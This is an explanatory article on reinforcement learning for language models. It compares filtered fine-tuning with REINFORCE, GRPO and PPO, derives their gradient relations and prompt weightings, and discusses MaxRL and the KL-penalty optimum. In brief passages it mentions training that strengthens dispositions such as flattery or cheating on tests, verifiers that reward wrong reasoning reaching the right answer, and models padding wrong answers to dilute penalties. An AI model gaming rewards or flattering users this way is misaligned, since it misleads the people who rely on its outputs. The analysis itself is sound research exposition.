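# How much of reinforcement learning on language models is filtering the model's own good samples

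## The training loop and the two questions about it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its actions and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the first model's weights to make the better answers more likely. The gains can be large. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that RL alone raised a model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

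In a simpler procedure with the same ingredients, the developer samples answers, discards those that fail a check, and trains the model on the rest as if a person had written them. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that this procedure nearly matched two standard RL algorithms on mathematics benchmarks. If the results are this close, RL on language models may consist largely of filtering the model's own answers for good ones. That idea combines a claim about the algorithm with one about what the trained model can do, and the two need different evidence.

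### One prompt and eight samples

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. RL researchers call the model a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over all the answers it might give to a prompt. The *base model* is the policy as it stands before the RL or filtering in question, and it need not be fresh from pre-training. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for instance, DeepSeek started RL from a model that had already gone through supervised training on 776,000 worked problems. A *sample* is one complete answer from the policy, reasoning included; papers also say rollout or completion. Here are eight, invented for illustration:

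| Sample | Reasoning | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 × 25 = 425; 425 − 17 | 408 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 × 20 = 330; 17 × 4 = 78; 330 + 78 | 408 | 1 |
| 4 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 × 25 = 415; 415 − 17 | 398 | 0 |
| 6 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 | 418 | 0 |
| 7 | 17 × 25 = 425; 425 − 25 | 400 | 0 |
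| 8 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 64; 340 + 64 | 404 | 0 |

A *verifier* is a program that checks an answer and returns a reward, here 1 if the last number is 408 and 0 otherwise. RL that uses a verifier's rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one sample for a given prompt is correct. If three of eight samples are correct, we can estimate p at about 0.375, though eight samples are too few for a precise estimate.

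This verifier checks only the final number. Sample 3 contains two wrong multiplications whose errors cancel, so it earns the same reward as sample 1. Real models also reach right answers through wrong steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) filtered a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions to grade-school problems by final answer alone and trained the model on what remained. Human raters then found at least one wrong step in about 20% of the solutions that reached the right answer. The raters often disagreed, and the figure is 8% if both raters had to find an error and 32% if one was enough.

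### What four methods do with the eight samples

*Filtered fine-tuning* keeps samples 1, 2 and 3 and trains on them by ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of every token in them. Samples 4 to 8 are left out of the training data, and their probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. Versions of this method include RFT, RAFT, STaR, ReST and expert iteration, which differ in what they keep. The RAFT procedure that Xiong and colleagues tested would keep all three correct samples and go on training the current model. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses an RFT procedure that also checks the intermediate calculations, so it would discard sample 3. It then keeps one sample for each distinct list of equations, and would keep both samples 1 and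 2.

*REINFORCE* is the simplest policy gradient method. For each sample, it computes the change in the model's weights that would make the sample more probable, then multiplies that change by the sample's reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, it keeps the changes for the three correct samples and discards those for the five wrong ones. One such update on fresh samples is therefore the same as a filtered fine-tuning update, except for the step size. Xiong and colleagues instead used rewards of 1 and −1, so REINFORCE lowers the probability of wrong samples as strongly as it raises that of correct ones.

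Most RL methods replace the raw reward with an *advantage*, a sample's reward compared with a baseline. If the baseline is the pass rate of 0.375, a correct sample has an advantage of +0.625 and a wrong one −0.375. *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses the mean reward of the group of samples for the same prompt as the baseline, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out this calculation for rewards of 0 and 1. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct sample has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77.

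The weights depend on how many samples in the group succeed. If one sample in eight is correct, it receives +2.65 and each of the seven failures receives −0.38. If seven are correct, each success receives +0.38 and the one failure receives −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. Because a sample's advantage depends on the rest of its group, developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. DeepSeek drew 64 per question for *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for *DeepSeek-R1*.

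With a reward only at the end, GRPO also gives every token in a sample the same advantage. In sample 4, the correct step 17 × 20 = 340 and the slip 17 × 4 = 58 both get −0.77. *PPO* (Proximal Policy Optimization) is meant to distinguish such steps. It trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Suppose the critic predicts 0.40 at the start of sample 4, 0.60 after the correct step and 0.05 after the slip, and the reward is 0. In the simplest version of the calculation, a step's advantage is the change in the prediction, so the correct step gets +0.20, the slip −0.55 and the rest −0.05. But according to *DeepSeekMath*, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train the critic to predict accurately at every token.

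| Method | Weight on each correct sample | Weight on each wrong sample |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| PPO, critic starting at 0.40 | +0.60, divided among the steps | −0.40, divided among the steps |

PPO and GRPO also use a rule called *clipping* to limit how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 when sampling it, and the limit is 20%. If the token is in a correct sample, it stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12, and if it is in a wrong sample, it stops once its probability falls below 0.08.

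Clipping matters when a developer makes several updates from one batch. Training is *on-policy* when the samples come from the current version of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used each batch for a single update, so the samples were on-policy and their probabilities had not yet changed. For *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of sampling produced 8,192 answers, which DeepSeek split into 16 smaller batches. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the answers.

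### Measuring the change

After training on many such prompts, the policy might answer 408 in six samples out of eight and 398 in the other two. Its pass rate would then have doubled to 0.75. Researchers use three other measures to describe such a change.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the usual way to estimate it. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. The original eight samples give a pass@1 of 37.5%, a pass@2 of 64% and a pass@4 of 93%. Repeated sampling can solve many problems that a single attempt misses. Codex, the OpenAI programming model introduced in the paper, solved 28.8% of the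 paper's problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's choices are. Over the final answers in the table, it is 2.16 bits for the base model, which divides its probability among five numbers, and 0.81 bits after training. When entropy is low, the samples are much alike, so further sampling is less likely to produce anything different. Papers usually apply the same measure to the choice of the next token.

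*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the trained policy from the base model. Each answer contributes its probability after training multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, and the divergence is the sum of these contributions. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Here, the answer 408 doubled from 0.375 to 0.75, so it contributes 0.75 × 1 bit. The answer 398 stayed at 0.25 and contributes nothing, so the total is 0.75 bits.

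The original GRPO keeps the policy near a reference model by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from its objective. DeepSeek set the multiplier to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. In *DeepSeek-R1* it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer kept the model near its starting point.

### From expert iteration to GRPO

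The filtering methods descend from work on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and applied it to the game of Hex. A tree search found strong moves, a neural network learned to imitate them, and the improved network then guided the next search. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar loop to a language model, replacing the search with a check of the final answer. The method sampled one answer per problem and, when that answer was wrong, gave the model the correct one as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning for a single round of sampling and training, with 100 samples per question. Gulcehre and colleagues (2023) introduced ReST, which repeats the training with a rising reward threshold. *Beyond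 Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified ReST to a pass-or-fail filter and applied it to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models.

Policy gradient methods developed alongside filtering. PPO was the common choice for language models until DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. That version used rewards from a learned model. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rewards from fixed rules, such as checking the final answer or running tests on a program, and made RLVR widely known. The full recipe for *DeepSeek-R1* still includes filtering, in a stage of rejection sampling and supervised training between two stages of RL. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with four samples per question. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in its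 field.

### Two separate questions

The question about the algorithm is whether RL's update rule does more than train on accepted samples. Researchers can test this by comparing several methods on the same model and prompts. RL might do more by penalizing wrong samples, as GRPO does with the −0.77 it assigns to each one, or by dividing credit among the steps, as PPO does.

The question about the outcome is whether the trained model does anything that the base model could not. In the imagined 17 × 24 example, it clearly does not. The new policy gives 408 more often and has dropped three wrong answers, but it produces nothing that was absent from the original eight samples. This is *reweighting*, a change in how often existing behaviours occur without adding new ones. Reweighting can also change how often a model shows a *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations,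 such as honesty, flattery or cheating on tests. For example, a model might go from flattering users in 3 conversations out of 100 to flattering them in 30.

A language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so "could not" can't be taken literally. Researchers instead choose a number of attempts, k, and compare pass@k. A model with a pass rate of 0.005 on a problem will almost always fail with one sample, but with 100 samples it will solve the problem about 39% of the time. If the pass rate is one in a million, 100 samples will almost always fail too. A trained model that solves such a problem reliably has gained something for practical purposes, even if the base model could in principle have found the solution.

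Answering one question does not settle the other. The results in *DeepSeekMath* point to a yes on the first and a no on the second. GRPO outperformed filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the algorithm appeared to add something. In the 7-billion-parameter model, RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote among K samples but left pass@K unchanged, as reweighting would. Neither result is conclusive. GRPO used graded scores from a reward model while the filter used only right or wrong, so the comparison changed both the algorithm and the feedback. DeepSeek also suspected that pass@K had not risen because it used a simple sampling method on questions from the model's earlier training.

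The opposite combination is also possible, because filtering can be repeated. Each round only selects from what the current policy already does, but training on the selected samples changes the weights, which also affects answers to other prompts. The policy then occasionally solves some problems it used to fail, those solutions pass the next filter, and training on them changes the policy again. After enough rounds, it may regularly do things that the base model almost never did.

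Addition in *STaR* followed this pattern. Without hints, Zelikman and colleagues' model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned faster. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and accuracy over all lengths reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. Hints add information from outside the model's own samples, so the run without them is better evidence for filtering. Even in that run, the prompts contained worked examples for every length up to five digits, so the model may have learned to carry out reliably a procedure it was already shown.

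Expert iteration went much further in Hex. Anthony and colleagues' system started with no knowledge of strategy and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. But it used tree search to find better moves than the network would have picked alone, and plain filtering of a language model's answers includes no such search.

Singh and colleagues used no search and no hints. Their filtered model beat its base model on pass@k at every k they plotted, and the gap was usually widest at k = 1. On a set of competition problems, one round with three times the usual number of samples reached 40.3%, while three ordinary rounds reached 41.9%. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if later rounds sample from a policy that has changed.

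Repeating the loop still requires the model to produce a first correct sample. If all eight samples for a prompt are wrong, filtering keeps none of them and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop without hints stalled once the model stopped solving new training problems, and that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

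The answer to the question about the outcome determines where a developer has to look for dispositions. If training only reweights existing behaviour, it can strengthen only tendencies that already appear in rewarded samples, and a tendency it makes rare may survive at low probability. If many rounds of training can build new behaviour, a model may end up with a disposition that no practical number of samples from its base model would have shown.

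## How filtering and policy gradients are related

REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards matches filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples, and the proof takes only four lines of calculus. The same proof lets us directly compare filtering, REINFORCE and GRPO, which on average differ only in how much weight they put on easy and hard prompts.

### The gradient identity

For a single prompt, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives the answer y, and r(y) is the reward for that answer. REINFORCE changes the model's weights to raise the expected reward, the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible answers. When rewards are 1 or 0, that sum is the pass rate p. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest.

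1. The rewards do not depend on the weights, so ∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).
2. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), so ∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).
3. This is an average over answers drawn from the policy, so N samples give the estimate (1/N) Σ rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ).
4. Wrong samples have a reward of 0 and drop out. If K samples are correct, the estimate is K/N times the average of ∇log π(yᵢ) over those K samples.

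Supervised training raises the average log-probability of the texts in its training set. If those texts are the K correct samples, the gradient of that average is the average in line 4. For the prompt 17 × 24, with three correct samples out of eight, REINFORCE therefore steps in the same direction as supervised training, but 3/8 as far. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves the same result, with the same factor, for models that train on their own valid plans.

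Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, which sets its probability p of answering correctly through the logistic function. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one. At p = 0.375, supervised training on the three correct samples has a gradient of 0.625. The REINFORCE gradient is 3/8 of this, or 0.234, which equals p(1 − p), the true gradient of the pass rate.

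Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the weights on wrong samples negative but does not change the average gradient. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so a constant multiple of it does too. With a baseline of 0.375, the three correct samples in the example contribute 0.146 and the five wrong ones 0.088, for the same total of 0.234. The baseline reduces noise. If four of the eight samples had been correct by luck, plain REINFORCE would have estimated 0.313, and the version with the baseline 0.266, which is closer to the true 0.234. GRPO's baseline includes the sample's own reward, which shrinks the average gradient slightly, by a factor of 7/8 for groups of eight.

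### Where the identity ends

With rewards of 1 and −1, the identity no longer holds for a single batch, because the update also lowers the probability of wrong samples. The average update points in the same direction as ∇p but is twice as long, because this reward is twice the 0/1 reward minus 1, and subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average update. Two methods with the same average direction can still produce different models, because real training takes many noisy steps.

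The identity also requires samples from the current policy. Suppose the policy gave a correct answer a probability of 0.10 when it produced the batch, and gives it 0.20 after a few updates. On average, the answer appears in the old batch half as often as it would in a new one, so an exact policy gradient has to count each occurrence twice, while supervised training counts it once. PPO and GRPO correct for the change by multiplying by the ratio of the new probability to the old, until the ratio reaches the clipping limit.

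Over several epochs (passes through the same data), the two methods have different objectives. Supervised training fits a fixed set of texts, so a flexible enough model would end up reproducing the old policy's correct answers in their old proportions, or memorizing the set if it is small. The corrected policy gradient optimizes only the pass rate. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that supervised training on accepted samples fits the successes of the policy that generated them, and is a policy gradient only if that policy is the one being trained.

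Some filtering methods deliberately train a different model from the one that wrote the samples. *STaR* restarts from the original pre-trained model in every round, as Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*. From the second round on, the samples come from the model fine-tuned in the previous round, so even the first training step is off-policy.

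### How much weight each prompt gets

The identity concerns one prompt. With many prompts, filtering and RL can differ in how much weight they give each one, even on fresh samples. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common algorithms with 0/1 rewards all do gradient ascent on some increasing function h(p) of the pass rate p, averaged over prompts. The gradient of h(p) is h′(p) ∇p, so the slope h′(p) is the weight that the method puts on a prompt with pass rate p.

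For REINFORCE, h(p) is p and the weight is always 1. Rejection sampling, in the version that Davis and Recht analyse, averages ∇log π(y) over the correct samples for a prompt. The sum of π(y) ∇log π(y) over correct answers is ∇p (line 2 of the derivation). Dividing by the total probability of those answers, p, turns the sum into an average, so the method follows ∇p / p, which is the gradient of log p. Here h(p) is log p and the weight is 1/p.

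In GRPO, subtracting the group mean doesn't change the average direction of the update, so only the division by the standard deviation matters. For a 0/1 reward the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO weights the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p), where the factor of 2 affects only the step size.

These results are exact only when the group of samples is very large. The last two rows of the table give the average weights for groups of eight, calculated from Davis and Recht's general formula.

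| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about log p | 100 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | about 2 arcsin(√p) | 10 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 samples | | 7.7 | 1.99 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | | 2.6 | 1.86 | 2.33 |

At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct sample and provide no training signal for either method, which is why the weight falls from 100 to 7.7. A developer who wants the full logarithmic weighting can sample each prompt until it has a fixed number of correct answers, but at p = 0.01 each correct answer takes 100 samples on average.

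Even with a weight of 1 on every prompt, prompts move the model by different amounts, because ∇p is small when successes are rare. In the one-number policy, ∇p is 0.0099 for a hard prompt with p = 0.01 and 0.25 for a medium prompt with p = 0.5. The REINFORCE update is therefore about 25 times smaller for the hard prompt than for the medium one. With large groups, the GRPO update is five times smaller for the hard prompt, and the rejection sampling update is about twice as large.

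Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the one over two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better choice varies by task. The choice of h doesn't change which policy is optimal when there is only one prompt, or when there are many and the model is expressive enough, since a policy that is always right then maximizes every increasing h. But h still affects how much weight each prompt gets during training, and a real run stops long before every pass rate reaches 1.

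### Equal shares or one pool

Rejection sampling weights the gradient of a prompt's pass rate p by 1/p only if each prompt counts equally after the filter. Suppose a developer draws 100 samples for each of two prompts, with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9. The filter keeps 10 correct samples for the first and 90 for the second. If the developer averages within each prompt and then across prompts, both prompts count equally, and the method performs gradient ascent on log p.

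If the developer instead puts all 100 correct samples into one training set, the harder prompt supplies only a tenth of them. The average gradient over the pool is 0.1 ∇log p₁ + 0.9 ∇log p₂. Since p ∇log p = ∇p, this equals ∇p₁ + ∇p₂, the REINFORCE direction. The number of samples that survive the filter is proportional to the pass rate, which cancels the 1/p in ∇log p = ∇p/p. Song and colleagues explain that REINFORCE and maximum likelihood train on the same correct samples, but REINFORCE draws prompts in proportion to their pass rates.

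Filtered fine-tuning can therefore correspond to either objective, depending on how a developer assembles the training set. Methods that limit the samples kept per prompt fall somewhere in between. For example, Yuan and colleagues keep one sample per distinct list of equations, so a prompt with 90 correct samples may contribute only a few.

Yao and colleagues treat the tilt towards easy prompts as a defect. They view the reasoning between question and answer as a hidden variable, and filtering as a case of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for problems with hidden variables. The method first infers which reasoning could have led to the right answer, then trains on it. Giving every prompt the same number of samples makes this inference poor for hard prompts. They instead set the number for each prompt from its acceptance rate and the size of its gradients. On mathematics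 problems, training converged two to four times as fast as with standard RAFT, and GRPO showed similar improvements.

### Maximum likelihood against expected reward

Whether logarithmic weighting is better in practice is an empirical question, and Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, tested it. Their starting point is that ordinary classifiers learn by maximizing the log-probability of the right label. A language model also has some probability of reaching the right answer, so one could maximize log p directly. The standard series for the logarithm shows how this differs from RL:

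log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, or 1 − pass@k. Maximizing log p therefore means raising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on, while REINFORCE maximizes only pass@1.

MaxRL, the method from Tajwar and colleagues, divides the sum over correct samples by K, the number of correct samples, where REINFORCE divides by N, the total number of samples. They prove that, on average, this exactly follows the gradient of the first N terms of the series. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. The version they train also subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward before dividing by that mean. If three of eight samples are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.67 and the wrong ones get −1. If only one is correct, the advantages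 are +7 and −1. Because wrong samples still get negative weights, the comparison with GRPO tests how prompts are weighted and doesn't show whether training on correct samples alone would do as well.

The first experiment compared REINFORCE and MaxRL on ImageNet image classification, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible. REINFORCE made little progress from its low initial pass rates even with a very large number of samples, while MaxRL came close to exact training once it had enough samples. In the second, a small model with about 3 million parameters learned to find paths through mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than RLOO, a form of REINFORCE with a baseline, with 128. MaxRL with 16 samples did better than GRPO with 128.

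A 360-million-parameter model was trained for up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and their pass@k fell far below the base model's. MaxRL was slower at first, but it overtook them at about 30 epochs and kept improving. Only MaxRL consistently beat the base model on pass@k.

The largest runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts and 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, and its pass@k was higher than both the base model's and GRPO's in 7 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same result.

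The methods in these runs differ mainly in how they scale the advantage, so some of the drop in pass@k that researchers have seen after GRPO probably comes from how GRPO weights prompts. Tajwar and colleagues particularly suspect the increase in GRPO's weight near p = 1, but they leave a detailed test to later work. The results cover only 0/1 rewards, on-policy training and fairly small language models.

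The theoretical case for log p is less settled. Davis and Recht object that log p is a true likelihood only if a question has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues define correctness by the final answer and treat the reasoning as hidden. This fits most mathematics questions but is less natural for programming tasks, where many different programs can be correct.

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) analyses a family of weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives REINFORCE and γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood. The best γ depends on the measure of success and on noise, and need not be 1. In a group of eight samples, REINFORCE scales the average direction of the correct samples by the fraction of samples that are correct, so a direction based on one success counts an eighth as much as one based on eight. Maximum likelihood gives both directions the same scale, although the one based on a single success is much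 noisier. A γ above 1 gives that noisier direction more weight than the one based on eight successes.

Song and colleagues used the likelihood view to remove the boundary between supervised learning and RL. They use one loss function for pre-training text, worked solutions and the model's own samples. Each correct sample gets a weight of one over the estimated pass rate, and each wrong one gets zero, so the RL part is filtering. For a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch on logic puzzles, mixing the sources gave higher accuracy and pass@16 than training in separate stages with the same total computation. Both sides of that comparison used a version of MaxRL, so the result supports mixing the data but is little evidence of how filtering compares with GRPO.

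### The argument that GRPO is supervised learning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and argue that GRPO reduces to an on-policy form of filtered supervised training. Their argument depends on two assumptions that are usually made when applying RL to language models. First, the state is just the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. Nothing outside the model responds the way an opponent would in chess. Second, the reward comes at the end, and the algorithm spreads it evenly over all the tokens. Under these assumptions, writing an answer amounts to making one choice and getting one reward, which RL researchers call a contextual bandit problem.

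They then simplify GRPO's objective by dropping the KL penalty, citing findings that it has little effect, and assuming that no probability has moved far enough for clipping to apply. Since all tokens in a sample share one advantage, they move the advantage outside the sum over tokens. Maximizing the resulting weighted sum raises the log-probability of correct samples and lowers that of wrong ones.

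To test the argument, they replaced GRPO's advantages with equal constant weights on correct and wrong samples. They kept the correction for reused samples, the clipping and the rule that skips groups in which all samples are right or all are wrong. They also trained a version on correct samples alone. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, with five samples per prompt. Accuracy on the test problems, in percent, was as follows:

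| Model and task | GRPO | Correct and wrong samples, equal weights | Correct samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.87 | 55.72 | 51.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.24 | 76.37 | 74.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.59 | 83.54 | 81.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.73 | 37.86 | 44.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.43 | 65.89 | 53.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 55.96 | 54.91 | 56.92 |

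The equal-weight version scores within two points of GRPO in five of the six rows. With about 1,000 test problems, chance alone produces differences of that size. On two larger models, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the equal-weight version also scored close to GRPO and PPO on GSM8K.

But the version that matches GRPO also trains on wrong answers, so it is not filtering in the ordinary sense. Apart from the skipped groups and the corrections for reused samples, it is REINFORCE, one of the oldest RL algorithms, with rewards of 1 and −1. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO's advantage formula adds little on these tasks, but weaker evidence that plain filtering would suffice. Training only on correct samples scored 18 points below GRPO in one case and 6 points above it in another.

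The tasks may also have been too easy to show a difference between the methods. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct scored 0.07% on GSM8K before training and above 80% afterwards with every method. DeepSeek had already trained that model on worked problems, so the low starting score probably reflects the format of its answers more than its arithmetic, and any method that rewards correct output can teach a format quickly.

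The argument also applies only to single answers with a reward at the end. Its assumptions fail when a model uses tools or talks to a user, because the replies come from outside the model, or when a critic assigns credit step by step. Samineni and colleagues also infer that RL may only be refining abilities the base model already has. The algebra cannot show this, because it describes a single update, while training repeats the update on a changing policy.

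Their account does explain why answers often grow longer during RL. The original GRPO divides each sample's contribution by its length, so an advantage of −0.77 spread over 1,000 tokens penalizes each token a tenth as much as the same advantage spread over 100. The model can therefore reduce the penalty on each token by making wrong answers longer. *DeepSeek-R1* presented the growth in length as the model learning to think for longer. In a Countdown run with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrong answers grew much longer under both GRPO and the equal-weight version. When the model trained only on correct samples, wrong answers stayed comparable in length to correct ones.

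### The best policy under a KL penalty

The comparison so far concerns the direction of a single step. Another way to relate RL to filtering is to ask which policy would be optimal given unlimited training and a model that could represent any distribution.

Without a KL penalty, any policy that gives only correct answers has the maximum expected reward, including one that always gives the same correct answer. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call the resulting loss of variety *distribution collapse* and list examples from translation, summarization and story generation.

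A KL penalty singles out one policy. With π₀ for the base model and β for the strength of the penalty, the objective is:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Now define a new distribution π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) cancels π₀ and turns the objective into

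β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum. The best policy is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a similar short proof.

With rewards of 1 and 0, every correct answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every wrong answer gets 1. The new pass rate is

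p exp(1/β) / ( p exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

For p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is e², or 7.39. The correct answers together have a weight of 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and the wrong ones 0.8, so the pass rate rises from 20% to 1.48/2.28, or about 65%. This reweighting doesn't change how common the correct answers are relative to each other, or the wrong answers relative to each other.

As β falls toward zero, the factor exp(1/β) grows without limit. At β = 0.1, the pass rate is already above 99.9%. In the limit, wrong answers have probability zero and each correct answer has probability π₀(y)/p. This is exact *conditioning on success*, the distribution produced by sampling the base model repeatedly and keeping only correct answers. Unlimited filtering of the base model and RL with a vanishing KL penalty therefore have the same ideal target.

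For larger β, the target corresponds to a softer filter. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which is mainly about image generators, gives the probability of accepting each sample as exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. At β = 0.5, this filter keeps every correct answer and 13.5% of the wrong ones. If 20% of the original samples are correct, about 65% of the kept samples will be, which is the share the formula gives.

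Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The base model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that when the penalty set by β is weak, training amounts to updating as if the evidence were certain, and when it is strong, the model changes only modestly.

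Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty accounts for the success of such training and that RL is a poor framework for it. They were writing about rewards from models of human preference, and results with verifiers support their view less. In Samineni and colleagues' runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the penalty lowered GRPO's accuracy only from 78.24% to 76.87% on GSM8K and from 71.43% to 70.82% on Countdown. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early.

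### Why a trained network falls short of the ideal

The formula describes an ideal target, and a network trained by gradient steps may fall far short of it. With a 0/1 reward and the β = 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, about 72 billion. The ideal policy would almost always solve a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts, but a training run with 64 samples per problem would almost never get the first success it needs.

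*RL's Razor* (2025) divides policy gradient training into two parts. The first accepts only correct samples, which gives exactly the current policy's distribution conditioned on being correct. The second takes a policy gradient step that moves the network towards that distribution, within the set of policies the network can represent. Korbak and colleagues warn that the ideal distribution may lie outside this set. Training repeats both parts, and each new target depends on the policy that the last step produced.

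The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models the policy as a mixture of solution strategies that all prompts share. Suppose one strategy solves nine prompts out of ten, another solves only the tenth, and the model uses each half the time. If training raises the first strategy's share to 90%, average pass@1 rises from 50% to 82%, but the pass rate on the tenth prompt falls from 50% to 10%. The ideal policy would choose the right strategy for each prompt, so no pass rate would fall. The paper proves that once strategies specialize like this, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower the pass rate on some prompt.

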